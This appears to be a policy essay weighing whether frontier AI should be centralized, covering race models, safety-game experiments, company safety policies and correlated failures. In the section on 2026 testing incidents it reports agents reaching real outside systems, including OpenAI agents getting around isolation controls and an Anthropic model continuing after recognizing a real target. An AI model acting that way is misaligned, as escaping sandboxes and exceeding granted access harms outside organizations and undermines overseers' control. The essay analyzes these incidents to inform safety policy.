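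Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but it raises the risk of catastrophe only when the industry is larger than the critical size. With fewer competitors, a better-funded firm may spend enough of the extra money on safety to lower the risk. Limits on computing power could therefore make a small industry less safe. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda favors considering a combination of policies that limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

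Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim only that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments, which falls short of an argument for a single project. A merger that slows everyone down also delays whatever good AGI would do, and if the danger is small, the harm from delay may well outweigh the gain in safety. The researchers also see promise in a cautious government project that enters the market alongside private firms and leads them to be more careful, without the state taking control of the market.

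### The prize and the shared hazard

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two reasons for firms in a race like this to go too fast. They want to beat their rivals, and they ignore some of the harm they might cause.

Gan's model covers what he calls the takeoff period, which begins with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose a fixed share of their computing power to devote to capability research. Another 5 percent goes to safety research and the rest serves customers. The hazard, or the risk of catastrophe per unit of time, rises with capability and with the speed of each advance, and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. Going slower means spending more months with dangerous systems, but also knowing more about safety when the most dangerous ones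 arrive. In the main version of the model, the second effect is larger, so delay saves lives on balance.

Gan calls the reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay the value of a month. A developer slows down until this value drops to a certain level, its hurdle. If one rule sets the same research share for every developer, and aims to maximize what they jointly expect to earn, the hurdle is just r, the monthly cost of waiting for future income. Gan sets r at 0.25 percent. For N developers that choose separately, the hurdle is

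N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

The first term is larger than r because of what Gan calls the hazard externality. Suppose a developer's extra speed adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that would ruin all three developers. Each loses 1 percent of what it expected to have, but the developer that sped up counts only its own loss. The danger therefore has to be three times as high to make that developer wait as it would if the developer counted all three losses.

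The second term comes from the contest for commercial leadership. Gan assumes that π, the prize's share of the industry's total value, is one half. The parameter κ measures how much arriving early improves a developer's odds of winning. Gan sets κ to 0.075, so a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. These better odds add nothing for the industry as a whole, because some developer wins the prize however fast they all go.

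With three developers, waiting costs 0.25 percent a month, the hazard externality adds 0.5 and the contest adds 7.5. The total is about 8.3 percent a month, or 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. For two developers the hurdle is 5.0 percent, and for four it is 10.6. The consequences are large:

| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
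|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% (the maximum) | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers, no reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumes that racing developers put half their computing power into capability research, and picks the value of κ that would lead three developers to do this. Because the model assumes that developers race this fast, it can't show that they will. It calculates how much slower they would go under a common rule (69 months).

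It is hard to imagine any authority holding capability research to 0.06 percent of computing power for almost six years. The version with a 12-month limit seems more useful. It lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent, which is about two-fifths of the reduction the unlimited rule achieves. Gan's common rule also counts only the developers' interests. It weighs their lost earnings against the delay, so a rule that counted other people's lives would presumably be stricter.

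The hurdles make the split between the two causes look clearer than it is. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but if the hazard externality is removed first, removing the contest closes only 39 percent. The order matters because the two effects multiply. A developer that ignores two-thirds of the harm puts three times as much weight on every advantage of speed, including a better chance at the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for about 65 percent of the gap.

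Gan repeats the exercise with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The racing hurdle falls to 1.7 percent a month, about seven times the common rule's, and the contest's average share of the gap drops to 44 percent. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 12 percent, no value of κ fits the assumption that developers devote half their computing power to research. They would devote more than half even without a prize, because the danger would be too small to deter them. Gan mentions surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent, although a full-speed race should be more dangerous than the average future those researchers had in mind.

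The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than its size. Competition speeds developers up at both risk levels, but it matters much less at the lower one. Another limitation is that each developer in the model picks one research share and keeps to it, whereas real developers would react to each other. In a model by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, firms can respond to their rivals, and a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing.

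### Restraint, openness and audits

If only one of Gan's three developers slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction the common rule would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, since in their model a credible commitment by one firm leads the others to slow down. The disagreement seems to depend on the size of the prize. In Gan's model, when one developer slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is large compared with what a developer keeps without winning it, and speed up if the prize is small. With three developers, the dividing line is a prize three times what a developer keeps without winning, which is exactly the ratio Gan assumes. A slight slowdown therefore has almost no effect on the rivals, and they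 respond only to a large one.

In the model, open source surprisingly slows developers to the same pace as the common rule does. If every developer publishes its capability findings immediately, nobody can get ahead. They all work from one shared frontier, where any developer's research changes the arrival date and the danger for everyone in the same proportion. Each developer therefore weighs the full hazard against its own gain in time.

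This arrangement is about as decentralized as possible, but Gan calls it an ideal case. Real developers publish late and keep some of their work private, both of which bring back the contest, and rivals abroad can read whatever they publish. Published findings also reach people who want to misuse them, a problem the model leaves out. If defenders can keep up with those people, that objection to openness is much weaker.

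Gan also applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies volunteered for safety controls and audits. The accord sets no limit on speed, so each developer's hurdle doesn't change and the race continues. Audits could still help by making developers put more effort into safety. If all three developers raised the share of computing power they devote to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent, even though they would respond by raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4 percent.

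The 54 percent is almost exactly the risk that the model gives for two developers instead of three, though Gan treats it as evidence of how little audits can do. Anyone who thinks merging two frontier developers is worthwhile for safety should think the same of a fivefold increase in safety spending, which an authority could require without merging anyone. It is unclear whether voluntary audits would raise spending by anything like that much.

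The model gives no reason to prefer a single project to a common rule. With one developer, the formula for the hurdle reduces to r, as it does for several developers under the rule. Both arrangements remove the contest and the hazard externality. The choice between them has to depend on something outside the model, such as which is easier to enforce.

Liability is another possible remedy. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) argues that an AI race stops only if developers themselves bear the losses from ruin, and calculates how much private liability would make waiting worthwhile again. Liability addresses the hazard externality directly, but a company can't pay more in damages than it owns, and after a true catastrophe there may be no court to award them.

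### When competition raises spending on safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a more ordinary market, in which one company provides a large language model and several competing firms build products on it. In the paper's example, the firms are travel agencies with customer service chatbots. A chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about canceling a booking, which would hurt the agency's reputation.

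The provider first decides how much to spend on making its model safe, then bargains with each agency over fees. Each agency then decides how much safety training to add for its own chatbot, and finally the agencies compete for customers. Accidents cost an agency money, through lost reputation or fines, and the cost grows with the amount of business it does. More safety training makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns.

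Tsoy finds that the agencies invest more in safety than they would if they acted together to maximize the industry's profits. Fewer accidents lower an agency's costs, so it can take business from the others. A cartel would see no benefit in moving customers from one member to another, and would spend less. The formula for the difference is fairly simple. With m firms whose products are similar to degree γ (between 0 and 1), a given cut in one firm's unit costs is worth

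(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

times as much to that firm as to the industry. For five firms and γ = 0.5, this is about 2.3. If doubling the amount of safety training halves the avoidable cost of accidents, each firm will aim for about 50 percent more training than the cartel would choose.

In both models, a firm gains by taking customers from its rivals, and the industry as a whole gains nothing. This business stealing makes Gan's developers reckless because they win customers by being early, but it makes Tsoy's agencies careful because they win customers by having fewer costly accidents.

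Tsoy's result doesn't mean that adding competitors makes products safer. Each firm's target falls as the number of firms grows, because a smaller firm has less business to protect. Under the same assumptions as before, going from two firms to five lowers each firm's target by about 17 percent. The provider spends more as firms are added, because its safety work is worth more when more firms use the model. Overall, safety tends to fall as the first few firms enter and to rise once there are many.

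Tsoy's model also focuses on competition among agencies, whereas centralization would affect frontier developers, represented in the model by the provider. The provider tends to spend too little on safety because its work benefits every agency but its fees recover only part of the value. Tsoy sketches a version with several providers and finds that competition among them lowers fees without changing how much anyone invests in safety. If that is right, merging frontier developers would not change how safe ordinary products are.

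Regulation does somewhat better. In the model, a minimum safety standard never lowers safety investment, though a very strict one could drive the provider out of business. Making the provider liable for accidents raises safety investment only if the liability is new and safety work can prevent most of the harm it covers. If a regulator moves existing liability from the agencies to the provider, the provider charges higher fees and nothing else changes.

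### Can buyers see safety, and who suffers without it?

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, safety always lowers a team's score, which is c − s. If customers strongly preferred safer systems, the score might be closer to c + s, and every team would choose complete safety to win. That would be a race to the top, in which developers gain customers, staff or trust by being safer than their rivals. The theoretical case for such a race depends on whether safety brings developers more business than they lose by taking longer.

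As a rough estimate from Gan's numbers, a developer that finishes a year late for the sake of safety divides its odds against each rival by about 2.5. Its reputation for safety would have to multiply those odds by at least as much to make the delay commercially worthwhile. That could happen in a market where most buyers are hospitals and banks that have had bad experiences before. It is much less likely if the first developer to finish gets most of the market.

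Buyers can reward only the safety they can observe. Even in Tsoy's model, buyers don't choose the safer chatbot in advance, and the agency suffers only once accidents become known and damage its reputation or bring fines. This works tolerably well for bad legal advice, which is common enough for customers to notice who gives it, but badly for a system that behaves well for years and then escapes its developer's control. Developers can't go through repeated catastrophes and build up a record for customers to judge. Customers also see little of the risks that arise before a system's release.

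The models also make different assumptions about who is harmed. When an agency's chatbot gives bad advice, the agency suffers much of the harm, so it has its own reason to prevent the next accident. When a developer causes a catastrophe in Gan's model, it loses what it had, but so do its rivals, and it ignores their losses. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. His result and Gan's can therefore both be correct, and a company could be careful about the errors its customers complain about while taking a large risk of catastrophe.

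The second kind of risk matters more for centralization, and rivalry usually makes it worse in all three models that deal with it. I would not put much weight on their numbers, since nobody has measured enmity, the value of the prize or the danger.

None of the four models includes an attacker. The harm comes from the developers' own systems, so better protection against terrorists, hackers and hostile states would not change the results. The race-to-the-bottom argument therefore holds whether or not attackers have the advantage over defenders. It assumes failures bad enough to ruin every developer, though they need not end civilization. Bova and colleagues note that the model of Armstrong and colleagues would also fit a disaster from which society recovers, if governments responded by banning the technology.

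The argument becomes much weaker if defenders can also contain a misaligned AI after it escapes. Developers would still race, and probably faster, because there would be less danger to hold them back. In Gan's model, when safety research becomes more productive, racing developers speed up and lose between a quarter and a third of the safety gain. Most of the gain remains, so a single project would have less risk of catastrophe left to prevent. If courts and customers could also trace the remaining accidents to the developer responsible, that developer's position would be closer to that of Tsoy's travel agencies.

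## Do real developers cut safety under competition?

The race models mostly assume that precautions take time and that developers respond sensibly to their incentives. There is little evidence on whether real developers cut safety to keep up. Researchers have run experiments in which volunteers and language models play the role of AI companies. Real AI companies have published policies that mention their rivals, and a few insiders have spoken publicly. Nobody has observed the same developer with and without competitors, the comparison that matters most to the case for a single project.

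### Volunteers in an AI race

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, 340 of whom finished, and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company one step forward and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately, earning 2.4 units instead of 1 against a rival who chose Safe and 2 instead of 0.6 against one who chose Unsafe. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

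Only the winner risked a "setback", which wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on which group the pair was in.

The payoffs create very different incentives in the three groups. The table below shows how much players who follow a fixed policy can each expect to earn over nine rounds, the average length under these rules. The last column shows what people actually did after the first round.

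| Cap on the winner's risk | Units each if both always choose Safe | Units each if both always choose Unsafe | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

With a 10 percent cap there is no dilemma, because both players do slightly better by being unsafe. With the higher caps, both would do much better if neither were unsafe, but each can gain by being unsafe occasionally. A player who chooses Unsafe once in nine rounds, against a rival who never does, wins outright and can expect about 99 units even under the 90 percent cap.

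Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful under the 90 percent cap than under the 60 percent cap, and that people's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would predict how they played. Neither prediction held. Players' behavior differed negligibly between the two caps, even though a winner who chose Unsafe in 56 percent of rounds under the 90 percent cap had about an even chance of losing everything. The researchers later added a group with a 10 percent cap, whose players were less careful by about a third of a standard deviation.

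They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players tended to copy their rivals. After a rival chose Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round more than doubled, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. The pattern was weaker in the kind of regression they had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being riskier than others throughout. That estimate was less than half as large and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

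The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Suppose both players have just chosen Safe, and a player who is level with the rival has a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe next. The estimates imply that a player one step behind would have about a 57 percent chance. But this result is statistically significant only if the analysis accounts for each player's first choice. Among players who have just chosen Unsafe themselves, those who are ahead seem slightly more inclined to choose it again. Averaged over all situations, falling behind had no clear effect.

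Every player had a rival, which is a bigger limitation for the centralization debate. Only the size of the penalty varied between groups, so we can't learn from the experiment how much more safely people would have played alone.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the game. Fernández Domingos and Han worked on this study too, so it isn't an independent check. Over the first five rounds, humans chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, and 73 to 83 percent for three of Google's Gemini models. Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe under the 10 percent cap and almost never did under the 90 percent cap, which is roughly how a pair would earn the most together.

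These figures are poor evidence of the models' attitudes to safety. When Pham and colleagues told a model to play a risk-loving executive instead of a very cautious one, its share of Unsafe choices rose by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. They also tested whether a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time.

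Pham and colleagues also ran larger races, with three, four and five companies. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, and another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-nano, did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Neither model's rate rose steadily as companies were added. But the payoffs changed along with the number of companies, so this is only weak evidence against the theoretical result that extra competitors usually make a race more dangerous.

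### From players to companies

These games are most useful for checking theory. At its main settings, Fernández Domingos and Han's mathematical model of the race predicts that 98 percent of choices will be Unsafe under the 60 percent cap and 2 percent under the 90 percent cap. Human players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time under both caps. If people respond to incentives this loosely, we should be cautious about precise figures from any race model, even one that correctly predicts the direction of an effect.

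We can infer much less from the games about how far a company would go. A developer has months to decide, lawyers and a board to consult, and a reputation to protect, which might make it more careful than a volunteer playing for £2. But a player's setback hurt nobody else, whereas much of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people outside the company. The loser of the game was also safe from setbacks, while a developer in second place could still cause a catastrophe. Real developers also can't see exactly how safe their rivals have been, as players could in every round, so they may copy what they fear those rivals are doing.

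### What the companies have put in writing

Anthropic acknowledges in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that it used to promise more. It had committed to reducing its own models' risks to acceptable levels "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". It now argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In the new policy, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

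An appendix sets out when Anthropic would delay a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That commitment holds only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. The appendix does not promise a delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is when a commitment would be most useful, because in Armstrong and colleagues' model a close rival pushes the leader to take risks.

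This is a change in what Anthropic promises, and it doesn't prove that the company has dropped any particular precaution because of a rival. Anthropic wrote in February that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", and it clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. The February version also adds a requirement that the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, approve the risk report behind any decision to go ahead in which an argument about rivals plays a major part. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

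Competition may not have been the only reason for the rewrite. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, mentions another. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a danger threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. A single project with the same rule would have the same incentive.

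The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also makes some safeguards depend on rivals. OpenAI writes that if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened, and conclude that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". Fortune (2025) reported that this provision drew criticism.

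The conditions do limit OpenAI, but they have a weakness. The more dangerous a rival's release is, the less OpenAI's safeguards affect the total risk, and the easier it becomes to argue that lowering them does no harm. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a careless rival's rate 2. If OpenAI judged that the overall risk would hardly change, the clause would let it drop to 3. The clause wouldn't permit an endless spiral, though. A rival with the same clause couldn't cite OpenAI's 3 as a reason to go lower, because it would have to remain more protective than OpenAI.

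These documents are serious evidence of what companies are willing to promise, but they are less reliable as an explanation of companies' motives. A company that wanted to relax its rules to raise revenue could also blame its competitors, since that sounds better. Evidence of what companies do would be more valuable. The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4. If those reports are accurate, they are closer to evidence of cutting corners than any policy clause is, although better automated testing can also shorten a review.

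### What insiders say

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the competitive explanation more plainly than the policy does. According to PC Gamer, he told *Time* magazine that the company didn't feel it made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Kaplan was in a position to know why the policy changed, but he had an interest in defending it.

Jacob Coxon, who had less to gain, resigned as a researcher at Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, so he probably gave up money, which makes it more likely that he meant what he said. But believing that AI is extremely dangerous is different from having seen a manager cancel a safety test to beat a rival, so his warning supports the claim that the stakes are high more than the claim that competition makes Anthropic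 careless. Resignations are also a skewed sample of employees' views, because employees who think their company is careful seldom announce that they are staying.

### When rivals copy each other's precautions

Some evidence suggests that competition doesn't always lead developers to cut safety. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported. A race to the top might begin this way, and the episode is some evidence against the view that acting alone is futile. But so far the two companies have only made promises, and having evaluators inside a company doesn't necessarily slow its work. The companies had already cooperated in 2025, when they tested each other's models for signs of misalignment and published the results.

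Anthropic's policy suggests why rivals may match some precautions and not others. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, the company promises to make a significant effort to match it, but "will not necessarily delay AI development and deployment" to do so. Competition probably does little harm to precautions that take hardly any time, and may even help them spread. Slow and expensive precautions are most at risk, but developers sometimes still take them. OpenAI, for example, paused some of its training in 2026 after security incidents involving its own agents.

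### What aviation can and can't teach us

*The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (Will Hunt, 2020) examined aviation, a competitive industry with an excellent safety record. Hunt interviewed aviation experts to find out whether competition was pushing companies to adopt AI recklessly. He found little evidence of a race to the bottom and some evidence of a slow race to the top. The industry had been hesitant to put advanced AI into systems that lives depend on, partly because of extensive safety regulation.

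Aviation companies have unusually strong reasons to be careful. Crashes make the news, investigators can usually find the cause, and passengers can choose another airline. A manufacturer also can't get ahead by skipping certification, because regulators won't let an uncertified airliner carry passengers. Competing companies therefore all have to meet the same minimum standard.

Even this industry has had serious failures. Boeing updated its 737 under pressure from a more efficient Airbus model, and two of the new 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing hurried even though it had only one major competitor in the market for large airliners.

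Customers can punish AI developers, like the travel agencies in Tsoy's model, only for failures that become known. American developers can also release a frontier model without anything like an aircraft certificate. Hunt's findings therefore give some reason to think competition and safety can coexist under strict common standards, but much less reason to think they can coexist without such standards.

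### What pressure would remain inside a single project?

A single national project would have no domestic competitors but would still have foreign ones. Anthropic's commitments refer to competitors in general, not only American ones, and the same reasoning would apply to a national project that feared a Chinese developer. Only an international project that included every country able to build frontier AI would remove this competitive pressure.

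Governments may also be more willing than companies to trade safety for speed. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He finds it in statements by politicians and companies, including an OpenAI submission to the US government that warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Officials who accept this argument when private companies are racing would probably accept it at least as readily for a government project.

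Abiri thinks it is pointless to give up lasting safeguards for a lead, because leads are temporary. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. This is a good objection, but it also means that a careful project would have little time to spend on safety before a rival caught up. If a national project adopted Anthropic's rule and delayed only while it had a significant lead, it might seldom have to delay.

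Political deadlines could replace commercial ones. NASA had no American rival in human spaceflight in January 1986, when engineers warned that cold could make the seals in the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets fail. NASA launched the shuttle anyway, and it broke apart, killing all seven people aboard. The presidential commission on the accident found that NASA's ambitious flight schedule had strained the program. An AI project whose leaders had promised results before an election or a summit could come under similar pressure, and worried staff might have no competitor to move to.

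Teams inside the project might also compete for computing power, promotion, or the chance to have their model chosen. This is probably the easiest of the remaining pressures to control, because a director can give every team the same safety rules and reward teams that find problems, whereas no one has that authority over independent companies. But the director could also encourage the competition to speed up the work, especially near a deadline.

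The case for a single project is strongest if developers hurry mainly because of commercial rivalry, and much weaker if governments are already in a hurry too. The company documents give some support to the first explanation, but they can't show that a government would be more patient.

Like the race models, this evidence concerns how developers treat the safety of their own systems, so the argument still doesn't depend on offense dominance. OpenAI's framework distinguishes safeguards against malicious users from safeguards against a misaligned model. Relaxing the safeguards against malicious users does less harm if defenders can cope with what those users do, but relaxing the safeguards against a misaligned model does less harm only if defenders can also contain an escaped AI.

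## Do more developers mean a greater chance of a misaligned AI?

Even a developer that never hurries has some chance of building a misaligned AI, and five such developers have five chances to do so instead of one. This argument for centralization came up in replies to Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's Forethought essay on whether there should be just one Western AGI project. One critic compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn, like Bostrom's urn of technologies, but filled with aligned and misaligned AIs. Each additional project means another draw, so if one bad draw can be catastrophic, the world should build as few AGIs as it can and inspect each one carefully.

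This argument is separate from the race to the bottom. Haste makes each AI more likely to be misaligned, but having more developers raises the chance that at least one builds a misaligned AI even if nobody is in a hurry.

### Adding up the chances

Let p be the chance that one developer builds a misaligned AI that will cause a catastrophe unless someone stops it. The chance that the developer avoids this is 1 − p. If n developers succeed or fail independently of each other, the chance that they all avoid it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance that at least one fails is

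1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 5 percent, the risk is about 10 percent for two developers, 23 percent for five and 40 percent for ten. When p is small, the formula gives roughly n times p, so five developers look almost five times as dangerous as one.

Nobody knows the true value of p, and the argument matters much less when p is very low or very high. If p is 0.1 percent, five developers together carry a risk of only 0.5 percent. If p is 90 percent, a single project already carries a 90 percent risk, and four more can add at most 10 percentage points.

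The formula counts developers, but each new system is a separate chance of misalignment. Suppose five developers train four frontier models each, and every model has a 1 percent chance of being dangerously misaligned. The total risk is about 18 percent. A merged project would probably train more than four models, since it would have everyone's staff and computing power. If it trained ten, the risk would be about 10 percent, so merging would roughly halve the danger, rather than cut it by about four-fifths as it would if the project trained only four. Even one or two companies can create many chances for something to go wrong. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, though an incident need not involve a misaligned AI.

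### Developers that share flaws

Independence is the least realistic assumption in the formula. Frontier developers train similar models on overlapping data and control them with many of the same techniques. If one of those techniques has a hidden flaw, everyone who relies on it may fail together. In the extreme case, where either all five developers fail or none do, the chance that at least one fails is 5 percent. When developers share some flaws but not others, the chance lies between p and the formula's result.

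For example, each developer's 5 percent risk might combine a 4 percent chance of a flaw that all five share with about a 1 percent chance of a flaw of its own. The chance that at least one developer fails is then about 9 percent rather than 23 percent. If shared and separate flaws are equally likely, it is about 14 percent.

There is good evidence that models from different companies make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. Models agreed substantially, and pairs of more accurate models agreed more. In one case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99.8 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although no public information links the two. If the pattern holds for the most capable systems, frontier developers' models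 make less independent errors than weaker models do. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers or model families may overstate how diverse a group of models is.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. The errors of each pair of models had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The paper suggests that overlapping training data and similar architectures and training on human feedback may explain this. But the measure may overstate how alike the models are. Two forecasters who correctly give every toss of a fair coin a 50 percent chance of heads will have perfectly correlated errors, because they make the same forecast and see the same result each time.

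A model that gives a wrong answer also isn't necessarily misaligned. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines a more relevant question, whether different alignment techniques fail under the same conditions. Its analysis is exploratory and covers only a sample of techniques, but it recommends that researchers favor techniques that are unlikely to fail when the leading ones do. A single project could follow this advice by giving its teams different methods, though its managers might be tempted to put all their resources into whichever method looked best.

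Shared flaws lower the chance that at least one developer builds a misaligned AI, but raise the chance that all of them do. If five developers fail independently, the chance that all five fail is about one in three million. If there is a 4 percent chance that a shared flaw makes them all fail, that figure rises to at least 4 percent. No developer would then have a sound system to help contain the others.

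### The 2026 testing incidents

In the spring of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into the real systems of outside organizations during security tests. The same outside firm, Irregular, ran the tests, and a setup mistake gave the agents internet access they weren't supposed to have. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular has since confirmed that the breaches by all four companies' agents were part of one issue. The urn argument would therefore overcount if it treated them as four bad draws by four developers. They looked like separate failures partly because the companies disclosed them separately.

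OpenAI also had a different kind of failure in July, when its agents got around controls meant to isolate them and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pardesi and Dey (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, contrast this with the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic. Counting the companies that had an incident would therefore overstate the number of independent causes. If the four companies had been one project that used the same testing firm, the mistaken setup could still have caused the same accident.

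The shared cause lay in the test environment, so the incidents are better evidence of correlated failure than of correlated misalignment. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic judges its own cases to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and it had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But the models' behavior still mattered. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said that they compounded the error by acting in powerful and unexpected ways, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*

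The three Anthropic models also responded differently to the same kind of opportunity. The oldest recognized that it had reached a real system and carried on. Another suspected that it was on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. The newest stopped when it realized that its target was real, though Anthropic would have liked it to stop sooner. This variation within one company is another reason to count systems instead of companies. Estimating how correlated the models themselves are would require knowing how often each company's models had such an opportunity and didn't take it.

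### Learning from other developers

The formula also assumes that developers learn nothing from each other's failures. Anthropic began reviewing its tests on July 23 because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face case on July 21. By July 24 it had identified all three incidents, which involved six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. The earliest dated from April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed the faulty setup before the review. A single project might eventually have found the problem, but it would have had no other developer's accident to prompt the search.

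Developers can reduce the total risk considerably by learning from one another. If the first developer's experience cut the danger from each of the other four from 5 percent to 1 percent, the combined risk would fall from 23 percent to about 9 percent. But developers can learn from a failure only if the world survives it and they hear about it. A company that fears lawsuits or embarrassment may not disclose its failures.

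Developers can learn from each other's successes too. In the exchange over Forethought's essay, supporters of multipolar development argued that one responsible company might find a reliable way to align AI and share it, or produce experimental evidence of danger that persuades everyone to be more careful. The formula for the chance of at least one failure can also be used to calculate the chance of at least one success. If each of five developers independently has a 40 percent chance of solving alignment, the chance that at least one does so is 92 percent, compared with 40 percent for a single project.

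This comparison is too generous to the five developers. They share ideas, so their chances aren't independent, and a merged project with all their researchers might have a better chance than any one of them. The critic also doubted that companies would give valuable methods to competitors. Still, the comparison shows that more draws from the urn are bad on balance only if one misaligned system does more damage than one well-aligned system can prevent or repair. The critic explicitly assumed this, because destroying or subduing humanity is easier than protecting it.

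### What merging does to p

Even if merging developers means fewer chances of building a misaligned AI, it could make each system safer or more dangerous. A merged project may hurry less, and it can put all of the industry's best safety researchers on the same system. But it also loses critics at rival companies, who have the expertise to spot flaws, no reason to soften their criticism, and their own models for comparison. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's systems in 2025, each had its own model and a separate team. Reviewers inside a merged project might work for the manager whose system they were reviewing.

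If five developers fail independently and each has a 5 percent chance of building a misaligned AI, a single merged project is safer unless its own risk exceeds 23 percent. It would have to be extraordinarily badly run to be that risky. But if the developers share most of their flaws, as in the example with a combined risk of 9 percent, the merged project is more dangerous if its risk exceeds 9 percent. This could happen if one dominant group inside the project chose a poor method and nobody outside could show that another worked better. As developers share more flaws, their number matters less and the quality of the merged project matters more.

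### What if others can contain the failure?

So far, every misaligned AI has led to a catastrophe. In a defense-favoring world that includes misaligned AI among the attackers, other developers, governments and the targets themselves would contain some of these systems first. If they contain a share d of failures, the risk becomes

1 − (1 − p(1 − d))^n

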